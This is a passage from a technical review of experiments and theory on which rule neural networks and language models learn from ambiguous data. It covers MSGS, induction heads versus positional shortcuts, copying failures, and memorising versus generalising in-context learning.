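In the top row, the texture matches the class one time in ten, which is chance with ten textures, so it carries no information about the class. Further down, accuracy rises on familiar pictures and falls on conflicting ones, so someone who looked only at the familiar pictures would think the classifiers were improving. The last two columns are both necessary because, with ten classes, a wrong answer need not be the texture's. In the top row, 38% of the conflicting pictures received neither the correct label nor the texture's.

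Accuracy on conflicting pictures fell by far the most between 75% and 100% matching. At 75%, a quarter of the training pictures still separated the two cues, and the classifiers mostly did not classify by texture. At 100%, none of the training pictures separated the cues. Degrading the training pictures did not help when the texture still predicted the label perfectly, and accuracy on conflicting pictures was 6%. Networks trained from scratch relied on the texture at lower levels of matching. At 75% matching, they classified 75% of conflicting pictures by texture, compared with 29% for classifiers built on fixed features.

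*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that would explain why the last few separating examples matter so much. It treats learning as a search for the shortest message that conveys the training labels. The message consists of a description of the rule and a list of corrections where the rule is wrong. A learner moves from a simple rule to a complex one only when the complex rule shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the description.

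For example, suppose that a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and a complex one takes 1,000. On fully ambiguous data, neither rule needs corrections, so the simple rule gives the shorter total description no matter how many examples there are. If the simple rule is wrong on 1% of examples, correcting it takes about 0.08 bits per example, and the complex rule gives the shorter total after about 11,000 examples. If the simple rule is wrong on only 0.1%, the complex rule needs about 79,000 examples to do so. Real training only approximates this calculation. Paren found that, with a fixed number of training steps, giving a Transformer more distinct examples could slow its learning enough to lower its final accuracy.

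### Learning a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built the most thorough early version of the design for language models. Their dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set or MSGS, asks whether a model prefers rules about grammar or rules about the surface of a sentence. It has four linguistic features:

- whether the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb
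- whether it has an adjective
- whether its main verb is in the "-ing" form
- whether it has a construction like "Sue is eager to sleep", where Sue is the one who is eager, unlike "Sue is likely to sleep"

The five surface features are whether the sentence starts with "the", whether it contains "the", whether "the" comes before "a", whether it is longer than some number of words, and whether it is in title case. Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 20 tasks.

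Within a task, Warstadt and colleagues generated sentences in sets of eight by combining two options each for the linguistic feature, the surface feature and the template (the sentence pattern that the words fill). Here is a simplified set of four for one pair of features. The other four would express the same combinations in a second template.

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Use in the original template | Use in the new template |
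|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes | Training | Extra check |
| Some cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | Training | Extra check |
| Some cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | Small doses | Main test |
| The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes | Small doses | Main test |

The new template stops a model from succeeding by recognising a sentence pattern from training. The extra check uses sentences on which both rules agree, so a model that follows either rule should do well on it. A poor result would mean that the model had not carried any rule over to the new template.

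The linguistic bias score is the correlation between the model's answers on the main test and the correct answers under the linguistic rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If the model is equally accurate on both classes, the score is twice its accuracy minus one, so a model that is 90% accurate scores 0.8.

Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They pretrained 12 of them from scratch on ordinary text, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the published version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on the labelled sentences. The learner here is the pretrained model together with the fine-tuning procedure, so pretraining can change its inductive bias. They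 used nine control tasks, one per feature, to check that each model could learn the feature when nothing competed with it. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control, they dropped its results for every task that used that feature. They made 3,471 fine-tuning runs in all.

The models passed most of the controls even with little pretraining, though those pretrained on less than 100 million words had trouble with adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction. But on fully ambiguous data, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface rules. Only the published RoBERTa preferred the linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still often followed the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent a linguistic feature long before it learns to prefer it.

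The same pretrained models passed the controls and failed the main test, which is good evidence that ability and preference are different. The evidence about when the preference appears is weaker because it comes from a single model. That model was also larger than most of the others and was trained on other kinds of text, so training on more words may not fully explain its preference.

The preferences also varied greatly between pairs of features. Sentence length rarely beat a linguistic feature, but title case usually did. The published RoBERTa usually did not rely on the word "the", even when that word predicted the label perfectly. An average over the 20 tasks therefore depends heavily on which surface features the researchers chose.

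*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports MSGS scores for much newer models from a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Most scores were still negative, but a few models with modified architectures or training schedules scored strongly positive. So a model can prefer linguistic rules without training on 30 billion words, and one learner's MSGS results are weak evidence of how another trained on the same text would score.

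A network can learn a feature that has no effect on its answers. Shah and colleagues (2020) trained networks on pictures that each join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, where both halves predict the label. They found that swapping the photograph didn't change the networks' answers, which depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the largest components of the weights in networks trained on this task and found that they had learned about the photographs too. A test that separates the two cues therefore shows which one controls the output, but it can't show that the network failed to learn the other.

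### Small doses of separating data

When two learners both follow the surface rule on ambiguous data, a researcher can still compare how strongly they prefer it. Warstadt and colleagues did this by replacing 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 sentences in a training set (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule, a method they call inoculation.

Models with more pretraining needed smaller doses. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to mostly linguistic answers between 0.1% and 0.3%, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In the task that set irregular verbs against title case, ten sentences were enough to switch the published RoBERTa.

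A training set with even ten separating sentences is no longer ambiguous, because the surface rule gets those ten wrong. A model could still reach a perfect training score by following the surface rule and memorising the exceptions, but this wouldn't help it on the new templates in the main test. The dose measures how much contrary evidence it takes to overcome the learner's preference, so it is a finer measure than recording only which rule the model followed.

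Si and colleagues used the same design without any training. They put 16 labelled examples in a prompt to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and had it label a new text. They tested the original version and one trained to follow instructions. In one prompt, every example labelled 1 was a positive film review and every example labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. When tested on texts such as positive restaurant reviews, both versions tended strongly to label by sentiment. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use shallow features, such as whether the two shared words, while the instruction-trained version tended to use meaning.

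They then tried to steer the models towards the other feature. Averaged over tasks, the instruction-trained version followed the less usual feature on 30.5% of test texts. Adding separating examples to the prompt raised this by 21 percentage points, and explaining each label raised it by 34. For a model that understands language, then, separating examples aren't always the most effective way to specify a rule. Strong preferences were hard to shift: the instruction-trained version kept classifying by sentiment when an instruction told it to use punctuation, and also when, in a separate test, the examples pointed to punctuation. (The same question for prompts added during fine-tuning comes in "Designed fine-tuning of pretrained language models".)

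### Evidence from the rest of the training data

Training data can also favour one rule over another without containing any example that distinguishes them. This happens in the question task, where the linear rule moves the first auxiliary and the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. The training questions come only from statements like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where the first auxiliary belongs to the main verb, so both rules give the same question.

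Qin and colleagues found that the statements a network copies determine which rule it applies to questions. They attribute this to the demands of predicting the next word. If extra clauses come only at the end of a sentence, the network can usually match a verb to its subject by looking at the word before the verb. But if a clause comes between the subject and the verb, the network has to track two subjects at once, and a tree-like representation of the sentence does this more efficiently. The network can then use that representation for questions too.

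A second task supports this explanation. The network has to change "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense. The hierarchical rule gives "smiles", which agrees with "zebra", while the linear rule gives "smile", which agrees with the nearest noun, "peacocks". When 5% of the training sentences had a clause between subject and verb, most runs did worse than chance on sentences where a phrase like "behind the peacocks" separated the two. As the share rose to 50%, most runs learned the hierarchical rule for both kinds of sentence. The variety of sentence structures also matters, as discussed in "How varied training data favours a general algorithm over a shortcut".

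*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) uses several tasks of this kind to compare architectures, including German questions and a task where the network has to move either a sentence's object or its second noun phrase. Using several tasks is a good precaution because a learner that prefers the hierarchical rule only for English questions probably has a narrower bias than a general preference for hierarchy.

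Natural text is harder to keep ambiguous than generated sentences. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 million to 100 million words chosen to resemble what children hear and read. Of the sentences in this text, 0.22% gave direct evidence about question formation. They varied the amount of direct evidence for four grammatical phenomena and found that models could do better than chance after training on as few as 10 million words, though they improved more slowly than children as the text grew. Giving the models extra built-in biases improved their grammar overall but did not consistently help with these four phenomena. Scoring better than chance is a much weaker result than the near-perfect scores in the artificial tasks, and it doesn't show that a model applies the hierarchical rule throughout.

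Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence for a rule in one language affects what a model learns in another. They first trained a small language model on German, Russian, Japanese or English text, either with or without sentences that support the hierarchical rule for matching verbs to subjects. They then trained it on English text with such sentences removed, and tested it on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. On their main test, where guessing gives 50%, supporting sentences in the first language raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.5% for German and from 51.2% to 51.8% for Japanese. Even with English as the first language, accuracy rose only from 56.0% to 61.5%.

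A control experiment suggests that this small effect comes from the model reusing something it learned about sentence structure, but mostly through words it already knows. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the two languages separate vocabularies, so that even a word spelled the same way in both counted as two unrelated words. The gain for German fell from 1.7 points to 0.8, and the gain for English from 5.5 points to 0.8. If the model had learned an abstract preference for hierarchy, it should have kept more of the gain, particularly from English to English, where the grammar was identical. However, they froze most of the network during the second stage of training, so it had limited freedom to adapt.

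### Why an average over seeds can describe no network

These experiments measure a learner's inductive bias, so their results may not hold for a particular trained network. The question task shows how much a single network can differ from the learner's general tendency.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks with different seeds on each mixture of copied statements. When the share of statements that favour the hierarchical rule reached 10%, average accuracy on the deciding questions jumped from near 0% to about 80%. But the individual networks at 10% fell into two groups, one near 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Raising the share moved more networks into the hierarchical group, though some still followed the linear rule even when every copied statement favoured the hierarchical one. The mixture changed how likely networks were to learn each rule much more than it changed how consistently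 a typical network applied its rule.

Two peaks can be an artefact of strict scoring, which marks a question wrong if the network gets a single word wrong. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they used a continuous score based on the probability the network gave to the right answer. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest single-peaked distribution, also showed that the two peaks were unlikely to be a coincidence.

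An average hides these differences. Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks clustered around 70%, so that learner reliably produces networks with no clear rule. A set of 80 networks in which 56 scored 100% and 24 scored 0% would have the same average, but would come from a learner with a quite different bias, one that produces the hierarchical rule 70% of the time.

To tell such learners apart, researchers need to train many runs and plot each one. If 30% of a learner's runs end at the linear rule, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three runs in a three-seed study will be hierarchical (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds per condition, so their averages could hide such a split. With 80 seeds, a researcher would almost certainly see both groups and could estimate the smaller group's share to within about ten percentage points.

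## How varied training data favours a general algorithm over a shortcut

Qin and colleagues could make networks more likely to learn the hierarchical rule in the question task by changing the statements that the networks copied, but they had to find out by experiment which mixtures worked. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, they proved that a small network learns a general algorithm if its training sequences vary enough and a shortcut if they vary too little, even though both procedures fit every training sequence perfectly.

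### A copying task with two perfect solutions

Each input is a sequence of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, drawn from a small artificial vocabulary. A special token, the trigger, appears twice, and the same token follows it both times. Given the sequence up to the second trigger, the network has to predict the next token. If # is the trigger, the sequence "k d m # q b f r #" continues with q. Kawata and colleagues adapted the task from *Birth of a Transformer* (2023).

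A network can solve this with an induction head, a mechanism that finds the earlier appearance of the current token and copies the token that followed it. The induction head uses attention, the part of a Transformer that lets it draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. This is the general algorithm here because it works wherever the first trigger is.

The training sequences also allow a positional shortcut. In each sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the copied token and the second trigger. If this number, the gap, is ℓ, the token to copy is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at T = 2ℓ + 3. The token to copy is therefore always at position (T + 1)/2, so a network can find it without looking for the first trigger.

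| Sequence | Gaps | Induction head copies | Positional shortcut copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| k d m # q b f r # | 3 and 3 | q, from position 5 | q, from position 5 |
| k # q d m b f r # | 1 and 5 | q, from position 3 | m, from position 5 |

A sequence with unequal gaps is a separating input, unless the filler token that the shortcut copies happens to match the right answer. The two sequences in the table are equally long, so if a network fails only on the one with unequal gaps, an unfamiliar length isn't the cause.

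Training on many different gaps doesn't add any separating inputs. The shortcut is right whenever the two gaps in a sequence are equal, whether they are 3 or 30. Warstadt and colleagues, by contrast, added small amounts of separating data, so the surface rule failed on some training sentences. If variety alone changes what the network learns, it must do so through the network's inductive bias.

### How one gradient step builds both mechanisms

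The network in the proof has a single attention layer. It represents each token by three features: its position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. To predict the next token, it gives every position t a score:

score(t) = x_tᵀ W x_T

Here x_t holds the features of the token at position t, x_T holds those of the last token, and W is the attention matrix. Each entry of W links one feature of the last token to one feature of an earlier token. The network converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, then uses a value matrix to turn the tokens it attends to into a prediction.

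All the weights start at zero, so each of the T positions gets an equal share of attention, 1/T. Training then takes one gradient step on the value matrix and another on the attention matrix. Each step adjusts the matrix's weights once, in proportion to their effect on the error. *Birth of a Transformer* used a similar single-step analysis.

The step on the value matrix exploits the fact that the right answer always appears somewhere in the sequence, while any other token appears only by chance. After this step, attending to a token raises that token's score in the network's output.

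The step on the attention matrix then shifts attention towards the token to copy by strengthening links to that token's features. In "k d m # q b f r #", the last token is the # at position 9, and the token to copy is the q at position 5, which follows the earlier #. The step therefore strengthens both a positional link from position 9 to position 5, which is part of the shortcut, and a content link from # to any token that follows #, which is the induction head. Each token starts with only 1/T of the attention, so one sequence strengthens each link by roughly 1/T.

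A single training sequence favours neither mechanism, but the links add up differently over the whole training set. Sequences with gap 3 strengthen the link from position 9 to position 5, those with gap 4 strengthen the link from 11 to 6, and so on. Every sequence with the trigger # strengthens the same content link. If q_ℓ is the probability of gap ℓ and there is only one trigger, the strengths are proportional to:

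positional link for gap ℓ: q_ℓ / (2ℓ + 3)

content link: Σ q_ℓ / (2ℓ + 3), summed over all gaps

Using more triggers weakens each content link. With n equally common triggers, each trigger's content link grows only on the sequences that contain that trigger, so it gets 1/n of the total growth. The positional links keep their full strength because they grow whichever trigger a sequence contains.

On a test sequence with unequal gaps, the two kinds of link point to different tokens. The proof uses very large gradient steps, which make the differences between scores so large that the highest-scoring position gets nearly all the attention.

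### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise this competition in what they call the max-sum ratio, which compares the strongest positional link with the total over all gaps:

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ (q_ℓ / ℓ)

The ratio uses ℓ instead of 2ℓ + 3 for simplicity, which changes its value by a factor of at most 1.5 if all gaps are at least 4. The ratio is 1 if every training sequence has the same gap, and it can't fall below 1/K if there are K different gaps.

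A theorem for n triggers gives two thresholds for the ratio R, both of order 1/n. If R is below the lower threshold, the network copies correctly for every pair of gaps that fits into its context. If R is above the upper one, it fails on some sequences. The theorem predicts that more triggers will require more variety, but "of order 1/n" leaves out the constants, so a researcher can't use it to determine whether a ratio of 0.3 is low enough for three triggers.

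The three distributions below each have four different gaps, but their ratios differ. The last column gives the average of ℓ², which Kawata and colleagues use to measure compute, because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

| Gaps in training | q_ℓ / ℓ for each gap | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, equally likely | 0.250, 0.125, 0.083, 0.063 | 0.48 | 7.5 |
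| 4 to 7, equally likely | 0.063, 0.050, 0.042, 0.036 | 0.33 | 31.5 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25 | 10 |

When gaps 1 to 4 are equally likely, the positional link for gap 1 is much stronger than the others, because short sequences strengthen their links more. The strengths are more even with gaps 4 to 7. Making each gap's probability proportional to its size makes the strengths equal, so R falls to its minimum of 1/4.

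Kawata and colleagues proved that drawing gaps from 1 to n, with probabilities proportional to the gap, also gives the lowest average ℓ² for which R is 1/n. If the gaps are equally likely and start at 1, they have to run to 31 to bring R down to 1/4, and the average ℓ² is 336 instead of 10. To reach 1/8, they have to run to 1,674, whereas equally likely gaps that start at 8 only have to run to 20.

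The result is less useful for designing training data than it looks. The theorem about the two mechanisms assumes gaps of at least 4, so it doesn't cover a distribution that starts at 1. Replacing 2ℓ + 3 with ℓ also matters most for short gaps. With the exact weights, the last two rows of the table both have R = 0.31, so the "optimal" distribution loses its advantage in R, though it still takes less compute. The calculation also includes the compute for each sequence but not the number of sequences the network needs.

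The ratio also falls when the gaps get longer without getting more varied, so an experiment that widens the range by raising its maximum changes both the length and the variety of the gaps (see "Lessons from econometrics on what an intervention on data shows").

The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, so adding more sequences of the same kind can't make up for too little variety. In the simplified attention model of *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024), by contrast, more data alone was enough to switch the network from a positional mechanism to one based on content. The results differ because the target in that model partly depended on content, so a purely positional mechanism could not fit it fully. In the copying task, the positional shortcut makes no errors on training sequences, however many there are.

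### The errors that the shortcut predicts

Kawata and colleagues trained one-layer networks for every combination of shortest and longest gap between 3 and 15. Each network saw 8,192 training sequences, in which all gaps within its range were equally likely. They then tested it on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps, whose total lengths could have occurred in training. For a given shortest gap, accuracy tended to rise with the longest gap. With more triggers, the networks needed a wider range of gaps to succeed, as the theory predicts.

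The attention matrices also changed as expected. In an example with two triggers, training on gap 3 alone produced a strong link from position 9 to position 5 and a weaker content link. Training on gaps 3 to 8, which lowers the max-sum ratio from 1 to 0.27, produced several weak positional links and a dominant content link.

Low accuracy on unequal gaps would be only weak evidence for the positional shortcut. If there are 31 possible answers, a network that guesses at random gets about 97% of the test sequences wrong. A network that uses the shortcut does too, because the filler token it copies matches the right answer only about 3% of the time.

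Recording the wrong answers distinguishes the shortcut network from the guessing network. If the shortcut network departs from the shortcut 10% of the time, it outputs the token at position (T + 1)/2 on about 90% of the sequences, while the guessing network does so on about 3%. Each such answer multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of the shortcut by about 28, and three of them multiply it by more than 20,000. Kawata and colleagues counted these answers and found them most common when the shortest and longest gaps were close in length, and rarer as the longest gap increased.

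They also found an error that would be hard to predict from the task alone. Besides the positional and content links, the gradient step creates mixed links, some of which run from the trigger's identity to a position. When the gaps are equally likely, the strongest of these leads to the position of the copied token in the shortest training sequences. A network that relies on this link copies from that position no matter where the second trigger is. The derivation revealed this mechanism, so finding its error supports both the theory of how training builds the links and the claim that the networks use position.

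The raw frequency of this error overstates the evidence, though, because Kawata and colleagues did not exclude sequences where that position holds the right answer. With gaps from 3 to 15, this happens in about 7% of test sequences, so even a perfect induction head would appear to make the error at least that often. Only the amount by which the rate exceeds this baseline counts as evidence.

### From one gradient step to ordinary training

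An induction head normally needs two layers. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain why in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The token to copy initially carries no information about the token before it, so one layer has to add that information before another can use it to find the token to copy. Kawata and colleagues gave their network the previous token's identity as a feature, so it didn't need the first layer to add it.

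They removed this help in an experiment with a three-layer Transformer, training all its weights together from random starting values with a standard optimiser and 32,768 sequences. More varied gaps again raised accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both predicted errors, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the simplified network. The transition was less sharp than in the one-layer networks.

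A gradual transition could mean that individual networks mix the two mechanisms, or that different seeds produce different mechanisms, as happened with Zhao and colleagues' six-layer networks. Qin and colleagues found such a split between seeds in the question task when the variety of sentence structures was intermediate, so it could plausibly have happened here too. Training stopped as soon as a network exceeded 90% accuracy on familiar sequences, and some networks might have changed mechanism if it had continued.

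The proof doesn't cover this experiment. It assumes zero starting weights, a single large step for each matrix, few triggers relative to the vocabulary size, and sequences that are not too long. A finite-sample version requires the number of sequences to grow with the fifth power of the vocabulary size. The proof of failure is also narrower than the proof of success. Kawata and colleagues showed that the network outputs the filler on a constructed sequence in which every filler token is the same, but they did not show how often it would fail on typical sequences.

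Other theoretical work relaxes some of these assumptions, but not all of them at once. Muşat and colleagues' 2025 paper follows an induction head through many steps of training and proves that its parts emerge in a fixed order. But training still starts from zero weights, and the task has no positional shortcut that the network could learn instead of the induction head.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied competition between circuits while all the weights trained together. In their simplified model, the starting weights could determine which of several circuits won, and a small change in those weights could change the result. This suggests that in ordinary training the gap distribution may affect how likely an induction head is to form without determining the outcome of each run. Their proof applies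 to training that starts within a special set of weights, and they have only experimental evidence that training from other starting points moves towards that set.

Broader training data are not always better, either. Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that decide whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can do this by a general algorithm if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its points, is at most 3ᴸ. Whether training finds that algorithm depends on whether most of the training graphs are within this limit. For a three-layer network the limit is 27, so adding many graphs with longer routes would make the data more varied but could push the network towards a heuristic. (Variety also affects whether language models learn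 new tasks from examples in a prompt, as "Comparing a network's predictions with several candidate algorithms" explains.)

### When matching content is the shortcut

An induction head can be the general algorithm for one task and a shortcut for another, such as exact copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked language models to reproduce a string exactly. A network that tracks its position in the string is always right. A network that searches the string for the last few tokens it wrote and copies what followed them, as an induction head does, can lose its place in a repetitive string, where the same few tokens occur many times.

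GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, failed on many strings well within their context lengths. They did worse on longer strings and on more repetitive ones. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the models mix the two procedures. The effect of repetition is good evidence for some content matching, since repetition would not affect a purely positional procedure. The effect of length is harder to interpret, because almost any imperfect procedure has more chances to fail on a longer string.

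They then trained small Transformers to copy strings of up to 100 tokens. Networks trained on random strings of two equally common tokens copied such strings perfectly but did poorly when one token was much more common than the other. Training on these unbalanced strings, which contain more repetition, made the networks almost perfect on every kind of string tested at the training lengths. But none of the standard ways of representing position let them copy much longer strings. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer with RoPE, the method most current language models use to represent position, can in principle carry out the positional procedure over a wide range of lengths. The networks' failure therefore seems to come from what training favours rather than from what the architecture can express.

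Changing the network worked better. Wen and colleagues gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row after every line break, so that each token in the copy had the same column as its original. A one-layer network with this change copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those it was trained on.

Errors can also help identify the mechanism in this task. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for some Transformers with limited numerical precision, once a run of identical tokens is long enough, one more token makes no difference to the prediction. A network like this that copies the whole run correctly will therefore keep repeating the token after it should stop. Current language models sometimes overrun in the same way. But the proof only covers networks with no position encoding or certain simple ones, not RoPE, so the similar error is weak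 evidence that current models fail for the same reason.

Guo and colleagues have much better evidence about a network they designed themselves. It can track position with several repeating counters, whose combined values first repeat after 5,005 steps, just as the combination of weekday and date would repeat after 210 days if every month had 30 days. The trained network copied strings almost perfectly up to about that length, well beyond its training data. Its accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just past 5,005, which copying by matching content would not explain.

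## Comparing a network's predictions with several candidate algorithms

Kawata and colleagues could recognise the positional shortcut because it predicts a particular wrong answer on each separating input. Researchers can make a finer comparison if every candidate mechanism is an exact predictor, meaning a formula that takes any input and returns a probability for each possible output. The network also returns probabilities, so researchers can run it and every candidate on the same inputs and measure which candidate's probabilities are closest to the network's.

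*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used this design to study in-context learning, a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Each input was a series of up to 16 examples of one regression problem with eight hidden coefficients, and the network had to predict the next value. Training used a limited number of problems, so two procedures were plausible. One averages the memorized coefficients of all the training problems, weighting each set by how well it fits the examples so far, and is the best procedure for those problems. The other, ridge regression, estimates the coefficients from the examples alone and is the best procedure for new problems.

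With up to about 64 training problems, the networks' errors closely matched those of the remembering procedure. With many more, the networks came close to ridge regression and could solve new problems. Training on more examples of the same problems moved the networks towards remembering below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 problems, and towards ridge regression above it.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, extended the comparison to four candidate algorithms. Their task uses Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, repeated this experiment and also worked out which parts of the network carry out each algorithm.

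### Four predictors for the same sequence

Gibson and colleagues drew K chains at random, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten states. Every training sequence came from one of these chains, and a two-layer Transformer learned to predict each state from the ones before it. The sequences were always fresh, so the network could not succeed by memorising them, but it could memorise the K tables. The four candidates are:

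- 1-Gen, which predicts each state according to how often it has appeared in the sequence
- 2-Gen, which predicts each state according to how often it has followed the current state
- 1-Mem, which uses the frequencies of single states to work out which training chain probably produced the sequence, then looks up that chain's table
- 2-Mem, which does the same using pairs of neighbouring states

With C possible states, the generalising predictors give the next state s these probabilities:

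1-Gen: (appearances of s + 1) / (length of sequence + C)

2-Gen: (times s followed the current state + 1) / (times any state followed it + C)

The memorising predictors average the K tables, weighting each table by the probability that its chain would produce the observed states (1-Mem) or the observed pairs (2-Mem).

As a smaller example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains, one that switches state 90% of the time and one that switches 10% of the time. After the sequence A B A B A B A, 1-Gen has counted three Bs among seven states, so it gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 44%. 2-Gen counts only what followed A, which was B all three times, so it gives B a probability of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%.

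Single states don't distinguish the two chains, because both chains spend half their time in each state, so 1-Mem averages 90% and 10% and predicts 50%. For 2-Mem, the six switches favour the switching chain by 9⁶, about half a million to one, so it predicts 90%. The table also includes a sequence that fits neither training chain well.

| Sequence so far | 1-Gen | 2-Gen | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
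| A B A B A B A | 44% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| A A B A A B A A B A | 33% | 50% | 50% | 90% |

In the second sequence, A is followed by A as often as by B, and 2-Gen's prediction reflects this. 2-Mem is limited to two tables and still selects the switching chain. However, 2-Gen and 1-Mem now give the same prediction, so this sequence alone could not distinguish them.

2-Mem has a lower expected error on this experiment's training data than the other three algorithms, so the data are not strictly ambiguous. It needs only about 100 states to recognise a chain, whereas 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to estimate the probabilities comparably well. Memorising is therefore a shortcut that is more accurate than the general algorithm on the training distribution, which makes it surprising that any network learns to generalise.

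### Measuring the distance to each predictor

Gibson and colleagues measure how far a network is from a predictor with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one prediction, this is

Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)], summed over the possible next states s

where p is the predictor's probability and q is the network's. It is zero if the two agree exactly. They average it over all positions in a sequence, then over many sequences, half of them from the K training chains and half from new chains.

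The new chains are necessary because 2-Gen and 2-Mem give similar predictions on long sequences from a training chain, where the probabilities 2-Gen estimates from counts approach those 2-Mem looks up. In the example above, a network that used 2-Gen would diverge from 2-Mem by only 0.04 after the first sequence, which is typical of a training chain, but by 0.37 after the second.

Testing only on new chains would not be enough either. A network might look up a table when it recognised the chain and count pairs otherwise, so its predictions on new chains would match those of 2-Gen. The averaged divergence would place this network somewhere between the two predictors without showing why. Gibson and colleagues also report the network's error on each kind of chain separately, which would detect such a network better.

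The divergence is a stricter test than comparing error rates, because two predictors can make equally large errors on different sequences. Park and colleagues also used a check that needs no exact predictor. They shuffled the states in each sequence, which preserves the counts of single states but breaks up the pairs. If a network relies on pairs, shuffling should change its predictions a lot. The networks whose predictions did change a lot were the ones closest to the pair predictors.

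### How the strategy changes with K and training time

Almost all of Gibson and colleagues' networks began with 1-Gen. What they learned next depended on the number of chains.

| Number of training chains (K) | Order of strategies during training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, later 2-Mem |
| Above about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then 2-Gen permanently |

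In the middle row, the network generalises for a while and then stops. Park and colleagues showed this by feeding their networks the pattern 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, which their random chains would almost never produce. A network in the 2-Gen phase continued the pattern perfectly. After further training moved it to 2-Mem, it followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to a third. A researcher who tested only the final network would not know that it had once used the general algorithm.

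Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94 as the result of a race between memorising and 2-Gen, whose circuit is an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training has more influence on the output and so receives more of the training signal, leaving little for the other. To test this, they slowed the learning of the induction head's first step tenfold without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead gave the network the identity of each sequence's chain, which makes memorising easier, the threshold rose about tenfold. Both results are good evidence that speed of learning sets the threshold.

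When competing mechanisms develop at similar speeds, the seed can determine which one a network learns, as in the question task. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds on the same 94 chains. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

The threshold at 7,000 is less certain because it comes from extrapolation. As K grew, networks stayed in the 2-Gen phase longer, and the durations fitted a curve that becomes infinite at about 7,000. The share of chains a network had memorised also fell as K grew, along a line that would reach zero at about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute this limit to capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing a layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into predictions cut the limit tenfold.

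Both thresholds depend on the network as well as the data. When Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, it needed 16 times as many chains before it showed a 2-Gen phase, presumably because a wider network memorises faster.

### Attention patterns that match the labels

Gibson and colleagues checked these labels, which come from predictions alone, against the network's attention patterns. Any strategy based on pairs needs one layer to attend to the previous state, and the first layer began to do this just as the predictions moved to 2-Gen or 2-Mem. The second layer's attention differed between the two strategies, forming the pattern of an induction head under 2-Gen and spreading over the whole sequence under 2-Mem. One-layer networks never reached either strategy.

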